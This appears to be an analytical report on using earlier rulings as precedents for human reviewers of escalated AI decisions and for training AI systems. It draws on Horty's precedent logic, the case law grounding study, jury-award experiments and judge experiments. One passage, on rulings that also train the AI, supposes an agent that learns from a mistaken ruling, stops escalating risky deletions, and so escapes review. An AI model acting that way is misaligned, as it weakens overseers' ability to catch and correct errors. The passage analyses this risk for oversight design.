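Search programs make this kind of mistake. The NevIR test uses pairs of documents that differ only by a negation, such as "The box is locked" and "The box is unlocked", with one query to match each. A program passes only if it ranks the right document first for both queries, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. In the original study, most programs did no better than guessing. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) repeated the study with newer programs. The best were language models that read the query and the candidate documents together to rank the documents, but they still did worse than people. Reading every stored ruling this way would be slow, but a language model could reorder a shortlist from a text search.

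Finding the right passage in a large store of rulings is hard. In *UK-PRBENCH*, Premasiri and Ranasinghe (2026) built a test from 64,284 British judgments. Each query is a paragraph in which a judge cites an earlier case, with the citation hidden, and the program must find the cited paragraph among 8,739 candidates. The best set-up ranked it first for only about half of the queries. One widely used embedding model, BGE-M3, ranked it first for 33% without extra training and among the top five for 50%. A panel showing that model's top five results would therefore have left out the judge's own choice half the time. Other paragraphs might have served the judge just as well, so the test probably understates how useful the results are. Rulings on escalated decisions are much shorter than judgments, which may make them easier to match, but they often omit the reasons that would show why a case is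 relevant.

### When an earlier ruling constrains a new one

The philosopher John Horty has worked out exactly when a precedent settles a new case. Horty (2011), in *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent*, describes the doctrine as a kind of logic, by which decisions in particular cases constrain later courts but leave them some freedom. In what Horty (2025) calls the a fortiori model, a precedent fixes the outcome if the new case is at least as strong for that outcome. If P is the precedent and N the new case, and each has factors for and against the outcome in P, the precedent constrains the new case when

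P(for) ⊆ N(for) and N(against) ⊆ P(against)

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. The only factor for refusal in ruling C was the legal hold, which the new request also has. The factors against refusal in the new request are the records' age and the customers' agreement, and C had both. The reviewer must therefore refuse. Ruling A does not require approval, because the new request has a factor against approval, the hold, that A lacked. Together, the two conditions mean that the precedent has no distinctions as Zhang and colleagues define them.

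The a fortiori model does not use the reasons that reviewers give. Horty's main account, the reason model, uses them to work out how earlier decision-makers ranked competing considerations. Under this model, the stated reason for a ruling outranks all the factors on the losing side. In ruling A, the customers' agreement outranks permanence. In ruling B, permanence outranks age, and in ruling C, a legal hold outranks age and agreement combined. A later ruling is permissible if it does not contradict the rankings already in the store. Approving the new request would rank age and agreement above the hold, which contradicts C, so the request must also be refused under this model.

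The two models differ when a reviewer's stated reason left out some of the factors that supported the decision. Suppose the agent next asks to delete recent records permanently, with the customers' agreement and no legal hold. Under the a fortiori model, the new reviewer is free to approve or refuse, because the records in ruling A were old and these are not. Under the reason model, the new reviewer must approve, because the reviewer in A gave only the customers' agreement as the reason and so decided that it alone outweighed permanence. The a fortiori model is the special case in which the reason includes every factor on the winning side. Reviewers who give only some of those factors can therefore make a ruling apply to many more cases, and those with long queues may not realise it.

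In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, Horty argues that courts build up a shared ranking of reasons piece by piece, instead of making and modifying rules. This suits organisations that want consistency from precedents, but it also gives a lot of power to whoever first weighs two reasons against each other. Models of this kind describe what a reviewer must do to respect precedent, but they cannot predict whether a moderator with thirty seconds per case will do it.

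### Distinguishing and overruling

Distinguishing ruling A does not change its ranking. The reviewer in A never had to weigh the customers' agreement against a legal hold, so refusing the new request does not contradict that ruling. Lawyers often describe the same move as narrowing a rule, in this case from "approve if the customers agreed" to "approve if the customers agreed, unless a legal hold applies". The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, building on work by A. W. B. Simpson, set two conditions for such changes: they may only narrow the rule, and the narrower rule must still support the outcome in every case that relied on the original rule. "Approve if the customers agreed and the company can restore the records" fails the second condition, because the deletion in A was permanent. Horty proves that following these conditions gives the same results as the reason model.

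Some systems of precedent would not allow distinguishing. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) describes a strict model in which a precedent binds whenever its reason applies to the new case. Under that model, ruling A would require approval because the customers agreed, but ruling C would require refusal because a legal hold applies. An organisation that makes precedents binding without letting reviewers distinguish them will quickly run into such conflicts.

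Precedents constrain reviewers only if someone controls which differences between cases count. Horty's models start from a given list of factors. A reviewer who could add to that list at will could distinguish any precedent, for instance because the new request arrived on a Friday.

Approving the new request would mean overruling C, because the two rulings rank the same considerations in opposite ways. If both stay in force, the store is inconsistent. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* gives an example in which two contradictory precedents require opposite outcomes in the next case. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) handles this by recording which court made each decision, when it did so, and whether it may overrule itself. A store of reviewers' rulings needs the same information, plus a mark on any ruling that no longer stands. Reviewers disagree so often that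 a large store will probably contain many contradictions before anyone deliberately overrules a ruling. If the store records the factors in each ruling, a program can list the contradictory pairs for a senior reviewer to resolve.

### Whether cases make good rules

Most rulings on a panel will not settle the new case in Horty's sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* uses "precedent" for following an earlier decision because the two cases are the same, and "analogy" for following it because they are merely similar. A panel mostly supplies analogies in this sense, and legal scholars disagree about how much to trust them.

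The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in 2006 that judges who make a rule while deciding a case tend to treat that case as typical of all those the rule will govern, because its facts are vivid and come easily to mind. Often the case isn't typical, since the disputes that reach a court are an unusual selection. Jeffrey Rachlinski, writing the same year, compared courts with legislatures and found psychological weaknesses in both. Judges, who see one dispute at a time, can miss patterns that are obvious across thousands, while legislators drafting a general rule may overlook details that a real dispute would have brought out.

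The objection about selection applies strongly to escalated decisions. Suppose 2% of an agent's deletion requests involve a legal hold, but half of the requests it escalates do, because the word "litigation" triggers escalation. A reviewer who sees only the escalated requests might conclude that holds are common and start requiring a lawyer's approval for every deletion. That would needlessly delay the other 98%.

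A ruling on an untypical case does more damage the more later cases it governs. Under the a fortiori model, it governs only later cases that are at least as strong for the same outcome, and there may be very few of these. If the ruling instead rests on a broad reason or sets a general rule, the reviewer's mistake affects many more cases. But narrow rulings give later reviewers less guidance, so an organisation cannot have both wide coverage and full protection from untypical cases.

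Legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who later co-wrote *Noise*, has defended reasoning by analogy. He argues that people can often agree on the result in a case while disagreeing about the theory behind it, which he calls an incompletely theorized agreement. Two reviewers might both refuse to delete records under a legal hold, one because the company could face penalties and the other because the opposing party in the lawsuit deserves a fair hearing. Feng and colleagues add that Sunstein draws on the philosopher John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust general principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. This makes an odd case less dangerous, because later cases can show that the principle drawn from it was too broad.

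Sunstein's defence seems persuasive for reviewers who have little time and different values. But people need at least a rough principle to tell which similarities matter, as rulings A and C show. And if two reviewers agree on an outcome for different reasons, there may be no single reason to record in the store, so only the weaker a fortiori constraint remains.

### Guiding AI systems by cases

Organisations can also use cases to guide the AI system itself. *Case Repositories* proposed this as a complement to high-level principles, which are hard to apply when values conflict. Feng and colleagues started with 33 legal questions that people might ask an AI system, many from a Reddit legal advice forum. In six workshops, 20 legal experts discussed what made an answer appropriate. For a question from a mobile game company, the experts asked, for example, whether any players were minors and what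 data the advertisers collected. OpenAI's GPT-4 then wrote variants of the questions that changed one such detail at a time. In the last step, members of the public would rate possible responses, from refusing to answer to giving specific legal facts.

The invented variants partly answer Schauer's objection, because they cover situations that nobody has yet brought to the system. But Feng and colleagues suggest that cases on which people take no firm stance may make poor precedents. Such cases are common among escalated decisions, so leaving them out would make a repository less useful for the decisions on which reviewers most need guidance. The paper describes how to build a repository but does not measure whether one improves decisions. Two members of the team also developed case law grounding, which shows earlier cases to people or AI models as they decide.

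*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models to judges because training data guides a model much as precedent guides a judge. Models and judges both sometimes face a new case that past patterns could resolve in several ways. Judges then turn to considerations such as justice or policy, and developers try to train models to act on values such as helpfulness and fairness. Caputo links training on written principles to Ronald Dworkin's view that judges should interpret law in light of principle, and case-based methods to Sunstein's account of analogy. The comparison is useful for thinking about how rules and cases should work together. It is weaker on accountability, because a judge normally names the precedents behind a decision and a higher court can check them, whereas nobody can reliably list the training examples that produced a model's answer.

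In CHAIRO, a content moderation system from Lu, Mou and Wu (2026), the embedding model BGE-M3 finds similar labelled posts to serve as analogies for each post in the training data. A language model learns to explain the moderation decision by comparing the post with its analogies, and a second model then writes an explicit rule from them. Finally, Lu and colleagues train the first model again on the rules, analogies and explanations together.

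CHAIRO, which writes moderation rules by comparing similar posts, scored 89.2 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed violations and false alarms. The same base model scored 83.9 when trained without rules and 84.7 with rules written from single posts. Choosing the comparison posts at random instead of by similarity cut CHAIRO's score to 86.9. Three people with moderation experience compared 100 pairs of rules and preferred those written from analogies 85% of the time. Retrieving similar cases therefore seems to help, at least for text posts and fairly stable standards.

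CHAIRO's trained model generates its own analogous cases instead of looking them up, so a reviewer cannot assume that anyone ever decided the case it cites. Lu and colleagues also measured accuracy against the dataset's labels, so a model that reproduces a mistaken label is scored as correct. In one of their examples, CHAIRO marks a post unsafe for saying that discriminating against people with low exam scores does not count as discrimination, a judgment on which reasonable moderators could disagree.

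### When rulings also train the AI

Once human rulings guide both the AI and later reviewers, a mistake can spread through either. Suppose a tired reviewer approves a permanent deletion despite a legal hold, citing the customers' agreement. The ruling appears on later panels, where colleagues may follow it and start a cascade. The company also adds it to the examples that train the agent. The agent becomes more confident about such deletions and stops asking permission for many of them.

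That second effect removes chances to correct the mistake. Suppose 20 similar requests reach reviewers each month, and on each one the reviewer has an independent 10% chance of noticing the problem. The chance that at least one reviewer notices it within a month is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If the retrained agent escalates only two such requests a month, the chance falls to 19%. Meanwhile, the company sees fewer escalations and closer agreement between the agent and its reviewers, which both look like progress.

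Whether anyone else catches the mistake depends on who it hurts. People can appeal when a platform wrongly removes their posts, so those cases may still reach a reviewer. Nobody complains about a wrongly deleted record until somebody needs it, perhaps years later in court. An agent that has wrongly learned not to propose a useful action may never produce a case for review.

The loop can also help an organisation. A correct ruling spreads in the same way, and one that contradicts earlier rulings may make the AI less confident, so it escalates more of the disputed cases. Lu and colleagues trained on a fixed set of labels, so their experiments cannot show which effect is stronger. An organisation could find out by sending reviewers a random sample of the decisions the AI did not escalate and hiding the earlier rulings while they judge.

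If the AI looks up rulings each time it decides, developers can overrule a bad one by deleting it from the store, and the change takes effect at the next search. Overruling is harder if they have already trained the model on the ruling. They must then retrain the model or teach it the opposite, and they can do so only if they kept a record of which rulings they used.

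## Experiments that showed earlier cases to moderators, jurors and doctors

In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2025) asked people and an AI model to judge online posts using either written rules or past decisions on similar posts. Other researchers have shown earlier awards to mock jurors and earlier scans to radiologists.

### Case law grounding

In this method, a program finds the 15 past posts whose embeddings are closest to the new post's. The participant marks each one as either a precedent, meaning it is similar enough to support the same decision, or not applicable. The program then adopts the most common decision among the precedents, breaking ties by following the precedent closest to the new post. If the participant marked no precedents, the program follows the closest of the 15 posts.

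These precedents are binding, and the majority decides the outcome. If a participant marks eight removed comments and three kept ones as precedents, the new comment is removed, whatever the participant thinks of it. Nobody records reasons, so a precedent that matches on the decisive point counts no more than one that only shares a topic.

Chen and Zhang recruited 35 users of three Reddit communities, who decided whether to keep or remove comments from their own community. Another 60 people, from the paid research site Prolific, rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. One group of Prolific participants had been targets of toxic posts, and the other had seen such posts but never been targeted. In each Reddit community and both Prolific groups, some participants saw the 15 past cases and others saw written rules. Each person judged ten posts.

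After marking the precedents, participants also gave their own decisions, which did not have to follow those precedents, so the same people produced decisions under both binding and advisory precedents. Chen and Zhang also ran the binding version with GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, which judged the relevance of each past post separately. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with people or a model using written rules.

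| Group | People, binding | People, advisory | Language model, binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | +16.0 | Not significant | +32.9 |
| Coronavirus | +23.3 | Not significant | +23.9 |
| AmItheAsshole | +3.3 (not significant) | +20.0 | +10.6 (not significant) |
| Toxicity, never targeted | +16.7 | Not significant | +23.6 |
| Toxicity, targeted | +19.1 | Not significant | +20.8 |

In four groups, people did better than the rule-readers when the program counted their precedents, but not detectably better when they saw the same cases and decided for themselves. This result is discouraging because many organisations would prefer an advisory panel. It may mean that people agreed a precedent applied and then ruled as they would have without it.

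The evidence for that reading is fairly weak. Chen and Zhang compared each version with the rules but report no direct test of binding precedents against advisory ones, and one result can be significant and the other not even when the difference between them is small. The samples were also small. The Coronavirus result comes from a single batch of ten comments, so a gain of 23.3 points is a little over two comments per person, and it would not be significant after a standard correction for testing five groups. The experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from an advisory panel.

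The pattern was reversed on AmItheAsshole, where people post about personal conflicts and ask who was in the wrong. Chen and Zhang suggest that its moderators tolerate ambiguous comments, which would make rules and cases differ less. That might explain why binding precedents did little there, but it doesn't explain why advisory ones did so well.

The participants who saw cases did not see the rules. A working moderator normally has both, so the experiment cannot show what precedents add for someone who already knows the rules. It is also unclear how much the human contributed. A program could skip the marking step and take a majority vote of all 15 retrieved posts. Chen and Zhang plot the accuracy of that method but report no test of whether people's selections were more accurate.

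They also estimated how accurate decisions would have been with fewer past cases, by ignoring any marked precedents outside the closest one, three, five or ten. Accuracy levelled off at about three or five cases in some groups but was still rising at ten for Games. With very few cases it became erratic, because a small change in the ranking could push the one relevant precedent off the list. None of the differences between one number of cases and the next was significant. Showing five cases may well be enough, but an organisation would have to check this on its own cases.

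### Matching the community's past decisions

In the Reddit task, the right answer was what the moderators had done with the comment. In the toxicity task, it was the average rating that people with the same history of exposure had given in an earlier survey, rounded to a whole number. Accuracy here therefore means agreement with the group's past judgments, and the precedents came from the same moderators and survey.

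This scoring favours binding precedents because it counts a repeated mistake as a correct answer. Suppose a community's moderators had wrongly removed every news photograph of an injured person. A reviewer who followed the precedents and removed the next one would score a point, while a reviewer who read the rule correctly and kept it would lose one. The design therefore cannot show whether precedents entrench mistakes.

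The toxicity scores may favour precedents because average ratings tend to bunch towards the middle of a scale, unlike one person's ratings. A program that copies the averages for similar posts will often match the new post's average exactly, even if the participant who marked the precedents would have given the post a 1 or a 5.

Matching past decisions is still a reasonable goal in some settings. A community's members may want moderators to enforce its unwritten norms, and newcomers can learn those norms faster from cases than from a list of rules. The result is good evidence that precedents can transmit such norms. But an organisation that wants to know whether its reviewers are treating people correctly needs a standard other than agreement with past decisions.

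Chen and Zhang do not report how often participants agreed with one another. They aimed to have three people judge each Reddit comment under each condition, so they could have calculated kappa or alpha. Binding precedents probably did raise agreement, since everyone who judged a given comment saw the same 15 cases, but the published results don't show this. Participants also did not see an AI system's earlier decision, as the reviewer of an escalated decision usually would.

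### Why jurors' awards vary so much

Jury experiments directly measure how much decisions vary, in a task where they vary widely. American jurors often have to decide how much money to award for a victim's pain and suffering, or how much to award in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. Courts give them almost no guidance on the amount.

Diamond, Saks and Landsman (1998), in *Juror Judgments about Liability and Damages*, showed 1,042 people eligible for jury service a two-and-a-half-hour video of a trial in which a plasterer sued a manufacturer over lung disease. Among jurors who favoured compensation, the standard deviation of awards for pain and suffering was 313% of the mean, compared with 138% for lost earnings and medical bills, on which experts had testified. With the most extreme 3% of awards reduced to the level just below them, the figures were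 still 154% and 75%.

Diamond and colleagues then looked for the source of the variation. They had asked jurors about 21 characteristics and attitudes, including income, politics and views on lawsuits. Only the amount a juror thought people should receive for other serious injuries, such as the loss of an arm, consistently predicted the size of awards. Jurors seem to have their own scales for converting suffering into money. These differences are close to level noise, the kind of noise that earlier awards seem most likely to reduce.

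Discussing the case did little to reduce the differences in awards. In the 24 six-person juries that awarded both types of damages, the standard deviation of the pain and suffering awards was 147% of the mean, compared with 179% for their members' individual awards after trimming.

In 1997, Michael Saks and colleagues gave mock jurors the average award in similar cases, a range of awards, both, or four examples, and compared these with no guidance and with a legal cap on awards. Bavli and Mozer (2019) report in *The Effects of Comparable-Case Guidance on Awards for Pain and Suffering* that the range, the range with an average, and the examples all reduced variation while changing the size of awards little or not at all. The cap did poorly and sometimes increased both variation and award size. Saks and colleagues chose earlier awards that fitted the case, so their experiment could not show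 what badly chosen ones would do.

### Showing jurors misleading awards

Bavli and Mozer deliberately showed some jurors unsuitable awards. They recruited people online and randomly assigned each person to one version of one case. They analysed 5,458 responses in the first experiment and 2,521 in the second. In the pain and suffering case, a 29-year-old mother was dying of cancer because a company had dumped waste in a river. In the punitive damages case, a car maker had concealed a defect in its airbags and a driver had suffered a brain injury.

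Control groups saw no earlier awards. The other participants were told what juries had awarded in similar cases, as an average, a range or a list of five awards, and that they could use or ignore this information. Bavli and Mozer invented these figures, basing them on pilot studies in which people had decided the same cases unaided. Unbiased lists centred on the pilot median. Biased lists centred well below it in the first experiment and at about three times the median in the second. The pain and suffering lists were as follows:

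| List | Narrow version | Wide version |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | $1.12m, $2m, $2m, $3m, $4.7m | $200,000, $500,000, $2m, $10m, $15m |
| Biased downwards | $560,000, $1m, $1m, $1.5m, $2.35m | $100,000, $250,000, $1m, $5m, $7.5m |
| Biased upwards (second experiment) | $3.6m, $5.1m, $6m, $7.2m, $8.7m | $360,000, $3.6m, $6m, $8.4m, $11.7m |

Biased lists shifted awards in the direction of the bias, compared with unbiased lists. But in the first experiment, the mean squared error, which combines scatter and systematic error, was significantly lower than in the control group under every condition. In the second, it was also lower under every condition, though two of the differences were not significant. On this evidence, jurors who see misleading precedents still set more accurate awards than jurors who see none.

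The result is less impressive than it sounds because a few enormous awards dominate the squared error. Bavli and Mozer counted any punitive award above $50 million as $50 million and took $1 million as the correct amount. In the control group, 13 of 249 people reached that ceiling. Each was $49 million off, and together they account for about 125 trillion of the group's mean squared error of 146 trillion. Seeing earlier awards cut the share of people giving such sums from 5.2% to 0.9%, which would by itself remove most of the error.

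A downward bias, by contrast, could add little to the squared error. The downward-biased lists for punitive damages centred on $100,000. If every juror had copied that figure, every victim would have received a tenth of the supposedly correct amount, but the squared error would have been 0.81 trillion, less than 1% of the control group's.

Bavli and Mozer anticipated part of this problem and repeated the main comparisons for the narrow lists. They first capped punitive awards at $5 million and pain and suffering awards at $10 million, and then used the average absolute error, which does not give large errors the extra weight that squaring does. Both biased and unbiased lists still improved accuracy. The benefit therefore seems real, but much of its size in the headline results comes from preventing extreme awards.

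Many AI review decisions do not allow extreme answers. A reviewer who must keep or remove a photograph, for example, cannot be wrong by a factor of 50. The experiment is more relevant to reviewers who set an amount with no obvious upper limit, such as compensation for somebody whose benefits an automated system wrongly stopped. Its relevance to the length of a suspension falls somewhere in between, depending on whether the platform sets a maximum.

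### Effects on ordinary awards

Bavli and Mozer also measured the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles, which extreme awards do not affect. By this measure, wide unbiased lists of precedents increased the spread of punitive awards, and precedents also increased the spread in several comparisons in the pain and suffering case. The middle half of the control group's punitive awards ranged from $100,000 to $3 million, while the awards on the wide list ranged from $10,000 to $10 million. Seeing that list may have persuaded jurors that almost any figure was acceptable.

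In the second experiment, which used narrower lists, every version reduced the spread. A panel of contradictory rulings could therefore increase ordinary disagreement even while discouraging extreme decisions. The reviewer of the bombing photograph might face a similar problem if the panel showed three removals and two restorations without reasons.

Unbiased lists left the median award unchanged. The mean stayed the same or fell in most comparisons because there were fewer very large awards, but the mean of the logarithms, which gives those awards less weight, generally rose. Bavli and Mozer suggest that the highest figure on a list may have raised some awards. Irrelevant numbers can also shift people's judgments towards them, so awards moving closer to the listed figures does not prove that jurors learned from the list.

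Jurors who saw earlier awards were somewhat more likely to explain their own (78% compared with 72%). Bavli and Mozer think this may reflect more careful reasoning, but a list of awards could also give jurors something easy to write, such as that they chose the middle figure. Either way, reviewers who see precedents might record their reasons more often, which would make their rulings more useful to colleagues.

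Narrow lists of earlier awards influenced jurors more than wide ones. For punitive damages, a biased list running from $50,000 to $100,000 lowered awards more than one running from $1,000 to $1 million, although both centred on $100,000. Jurors apparently treated agreement among earlier juries as evidence that the figure was sound, but that inference is reasonable only if those juries decided independently.

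### How much weight earlier awards deserve

A statistical argument explains why imperfect precedents can help. Bavli and Chen (2017), in *Shrinkage Estimation in the Adjudication of Civil Damage Claims*, treat an award as an estimate of the correct amount and ask how far to move it towards the average for similar cases. Their answer is a weighted average:

estimate = (x/σ² + m/τ²) / (1/σ² + 1/τ²)

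Here x is the award a jury reached on its own and m is the mean of the correct awards in similar cases. The variance σ² measures how much different juries would disagree about one case, and τ² measures how much the correct awards differ from case to case. Earlier awards should get more weight when juries disagree a lot and the cases are alike. The expected squared error always falls, from σ² to 1/(1/σ² + 1/τ²).

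The same formula applies to reviewers who score the severity of a post from 0 to 100. Suppose their scores for one post have a standard deviation of 20, while the right scores for similar posts have a standard deviation of 10. The reviewer's own score should then get 20% of the weight and the average for similar posts 80%, which reduces the expected squared error from 400 to 80. In practice the true average is unknown, and estimating it from the reviewer's score and five independent earlier ones gives an error of about 133. If the retrieved posts are a poor match and their right scores have a standard deviation of 40, the reviewer's own score should get 80% of the weight, and even with a known average the error falls only to 320.

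The formula assumes that earlier errors cancel out. If earlier reviewers were all too harsh, their average makes the new score harsher too. In the example with closely matched posts and a known average, precedents do more harm than good once they are systematically off by more than about 22 points. Somebody has to find the right answer independently to measure how far off they are, because this can't be worked out from the formula or a list of past scores.

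### Is the typical unaided award correct?

Bavli and Mozer had no independent source for the correct award either. They defined it as the mean award many juries would give if they decided the same case without seeing earlier awards. In practice they used the median, because a few extreme answers would distort the mean of a small sample.

The choice between the median and the mean makes a large difference. In the first experiment's control group for punitive damages, the median was $1 million, but 13 people awarded the maximum of $50 million. Their awards alone put the mean above $2.6 million, even if everyone else had awarded nothing. By the original definition, a list centred on $1 million was therefore also biased. The median for the punitive damages case also varied between pilot studies, from $1 million in the pilot for the first experiment to $500,000 in the pilot for the second. The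 list that counted as unbiased in the second experiment would have been centred on half the correct amount in the first.

Bavli and Mozer reply that their argument doesn't need a correct award. They claim only that reducing scatter is good and shifting the typical award is bad. They also call their approach conservative, because it counts every shift as harm, even though unaided jurors probably have biases that precedents might correct. That is a fair defence of the finding about scatter, but it means that "accuracy" in this experiment is closeness to what unaided people typically say. If most people undervalue a slow death from cancer, a list of awards that repeats their error would count as more accurate than one that corrects it.

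The legal scholar Mark Geistfeld raised this objection in 1995, as Bavli and Mozer acknowledge. He argued that if past awards are arbitrary and nobody knows how to determine the right award, basing new awards on them may treat like cases alike only in the sense that all of them get inappropriate awards.

Geistfeld's objection covers two problems. If past awards are arbitrary because they scatter widely around a sensible amount, a list of them can help, since the middle of the list will usually be closer to that amount than a single jury's guess. Bavli and Mozer's results support this. If past juries consistently awarded too little, the list will make future juries repeat that error more consistently, and Bavli and Mozer's experiments cannot rule out such a bias in any real set of awards.

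The experiments also covered only the first round of lists, which came from people who had decided without seeing a list. In a court that used the method for years, each new list would contain awards by juries that had seen earlier lists.

### Choosing comparable cases

Even if all the earlier awards were correct, a list of them would not help if the person compiling it chose the wrong cases. Diamond and colleagues give the example of a broken right arm. The comparable cases could be all broken right arms, only those of people over 65, or only those of right-handed people. Each choice produces a different list and perhaps a different award.

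They suggest letting both sides propose comparable cases and challenge each other's choices, as parties already do in property tax appeals. The judge would exclude any award far out of line with the others. Very little of this exists in AI review, where a search program picks the precedents and the person appealing normally has no say. The woman who photographed the bombing might know of three almost identical pictures that the platform left up, and the platform could let her submit them. The reviewer would still need to see similar pictures that moderators removed, since the photographer has no reason to mention those.

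### Similar scans for radiologists

Accuracy is easier to check in medicine, because doctors can often establish what was wrong with an earlier patient. Several research groups have built software that searches a collection of scans for ones that look like the scan a radiologist is reading, similar to the way precedent retrieval searches for rulings. Much of this work concerns interstitial lung diseases, a large group of conditions that inflame or scar the lungs and can look alike on a CT scan.

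*Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT* describes a test with two trainee radiologists and one expert. They read scans of 28 patients with verified diagnoses, in two sets of 14. In the set used to measure accuracy, they identified the right disease pattern in 53.6% of readings with the image retrieval software and 35.7% without it. Their confidence rose by a similar amount. The researchers describe both differences only as trends because there were so few patients.

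The same readers saw the same patients with and without the software, apparently without it first, so some of the improvement may reflect practice or memory. With the software, they spent 54 seconds instead of 104 looking at the scan itself, but 81 seconds instead of 31 on research. The total was 135 seconds either way, so the similar scans did not save time on these patients. An organisation that expects precedents to shorten its queue should measure the time reviewers spend reading them as well as the time they spend on the new case.

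The readers spent half as much time on the scan, which is not necessarily a problem, since their accuracy appeared to rise. But they would have had less chance of noticing if the retrieved cases had pointed to the wrong disease. The software's results matched the correct pattern 73.4% of the time, so misleading suggestions were fairly common.

Doctors also disagree about which earlier cases are similar. In *Evaluation of retrieval accuracy and visual similarity in content-based image retrieval*, two radiologists rated the five closest matches that a program found for each of 50 chest scans. One rated 53.2% of the matches as similar and the other 76.4%. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that treats small disagreements as less serious than large ones, was 0.52. Between them, they rated the closest match as similar 81% of the time and the third closest 65% of the time.

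The radiologists' disagreement matters for case law grounding, where the reviewer only decides which retrieved cases apply. If two moderators differ as much as the radiologists did, they could see the same panel, mark different precedents and reach opposite binding decisions. With a shared panel, some of their disagreement would then be about which precedents apply rather than about the outcome. This could still be useful because a supervisor can see which cases each moderator relied on and ask why.

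### Comparing the standards of truth

The three groups of experiments differ most in what they count as a right answer, and this determines which mistakes they can detect.

| Task | What counted as right | Mistakes it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Judging posts | The group's own past decision or average rating | Departures from past practice |
| Setting damages | The median award of people who saw no precedents | Shifts away from typical unaided awards |
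| Reading lung scans | A verified diagnosis | Wrong answers, including repeated ones |

The medical experiment has the strongest standard, although expert opinion often contributes to the diagnosis of these lung diseases, so even that standard is not fully independent of human judgment. It is also by far the smallest experiment. The jury experiments are large and randomised, and they are the only ones that deliberately gave people misleading precedents, but their standard is weak. Chen and Zhang's task is the most like everyday AI review, but their standard is the least able to expose a bad precedent.

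The difference in standards may also explain part of why the results differed. Advisory precedents clearly changed jurors' awards, whereas Chen and Zhang found no significant gain from them in four of five groups. Jurors had no scale of their own for setting awards, while Reddit users probably had firm views about what belongs in their community. But Bavli and Mozer also had dozens of times as many participants, and they counted any reduction in scatter as an improvement, while Chen and Zhang counted only decisions that matched past ones. If an advisory panel made reviewers more alike without bringing them closer to the moderators' past decisions, Chen and Zhang's measure would not have shown it.

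Some escalated decisions could meet something close to the medical standard. If an AI agent asks to delete records, the company may later learn whether anyone needed them or whether a legal hold applied. If an official upholds an automated benefit refusal, a tribunal may later examine the full evidence, though only for people who appeal. Researchers could use such cases for the missing direct test, in which some of the rulings shown are known to be wrong. In content moderation, usually no later event shows whether a ruling was right. The best substitute is probably a panel of experts who each judge the post without seeing any earlier ruling. If the experts disagree about values, the panel gives a majority view instead of a right answer.

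## Experiments that gave precedents to judges and to language models

Judges, unlike moderators and jurors, are trained to follow precedent. Yet when researchers varied the precedent at random, it often had little effect on what judges decided, even though many of them cited it in their reasons.

### A war crimes appeal with alternative precedents

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016), US federal judges had 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. An army's highest-ranking officer had supported forces that attacked Muslim civilians, and a trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting their crimes. The appeal turned on whether the prosecution had to prove that he "specifically directed" his help towards those crimes. Each judge received the trial judgment, a statement of agreed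 facts, briefs from both sides, the tribunal's statute and one earlier appeal decision.

Some judges received a precedent holding that specific direction is not required, which supported the conviction. The others received one holding that it is required, which supported reversal. Spamann and Klöhn also replaced the real defendant with one of two invented ones, either a Croat who regretted the war and later worked for reconciliation or a Serb who mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. Neither man's character was obviously relevant to the legal question.

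The precedent had no detectable effect on whether judges upheld a conviction, but the rates at which they upheld the two defendants' convictions differed by 45 percent. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character.

Spamann and Klöhn recruited 32 judges, and later analyses cover 31 of them. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) estimate from those 31 that facing the unsympathetic defendant made a judge 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction, with a 95% confidence interval from 8 to 61. They also estimate that a precedent for reversal made judges 15 points more likely to uphold it, but the interval runs from 11 points less likely to 42 points more likely. This unexpected result comes from the sympathetic defendant's cases. The published figures imply that four of ten judges upheld his conviction when the precedent supported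 it, and five of six did so when the precedent supported reversal. Groups this small can easily differ that much by chance.

Three judges also voted to reverse but wrote reasons that pointed towards upholding the conviction. The data contain only eight votes to reverse, so even a few such slips could matter a good deal.

### Could the experiments have missed a moderate effect?

Judging by the width of the interval, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of precedent only if the true effect was about 38 points. The interval extends only about 11 points in the expected direction because the estimate happened to be in the opposite direction. That limit is rough because the experiment had only 31 judges.

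In *Judges in the Lab*, Spamann and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger experiment with 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States. The judges again decided an international criminal appeal, and this time they also set a prison sentence. The precedent was against the defendant, in his favour or strongly in his favour. Spamann and colleagues also varied the defendant's character and used a short, medium or long sentence as an anchor.

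The effect of the precedent was barely detectable. Spamann and colleagues estimate that it was smaller than the effects of the defendant's character and the sentence anchor, neither of which should have mattered legally, and conclude that it could not have been much larger. With about 100 judges per version, a simple comparison of two versions would usually detect a difference of about 20 points but could easily miss one of about 10, which would still matter to an organisation that handles thousands of appeals.

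The computers logged which documents the judges used. These logs and the judges' written reasons varied by country, but not by whether the country had a common-law system, where courts are traditionally bound by precedent, or a civil-law system, where statutes have more authority. Working in a common-law system apparently did not make judges rely more on precedent in this task.

These experiments tested advisory precedents. Spamann and Klöhn call theirs weak, and Posner and Saran point out that the judges were free to depart from it. The tribunal's own rulings also conflicted. Its appeals chamber acquitted the real defendant in 2013 because the prosecution had not proved specific direction, then decided in another case in 2014 that no such proof was necessary. The results are therefore weak evidence of how judges treat binding precedents. Chen and Zhang's results with online posts also weakly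 suggest that binding precedents may have more effect than advisory ones.

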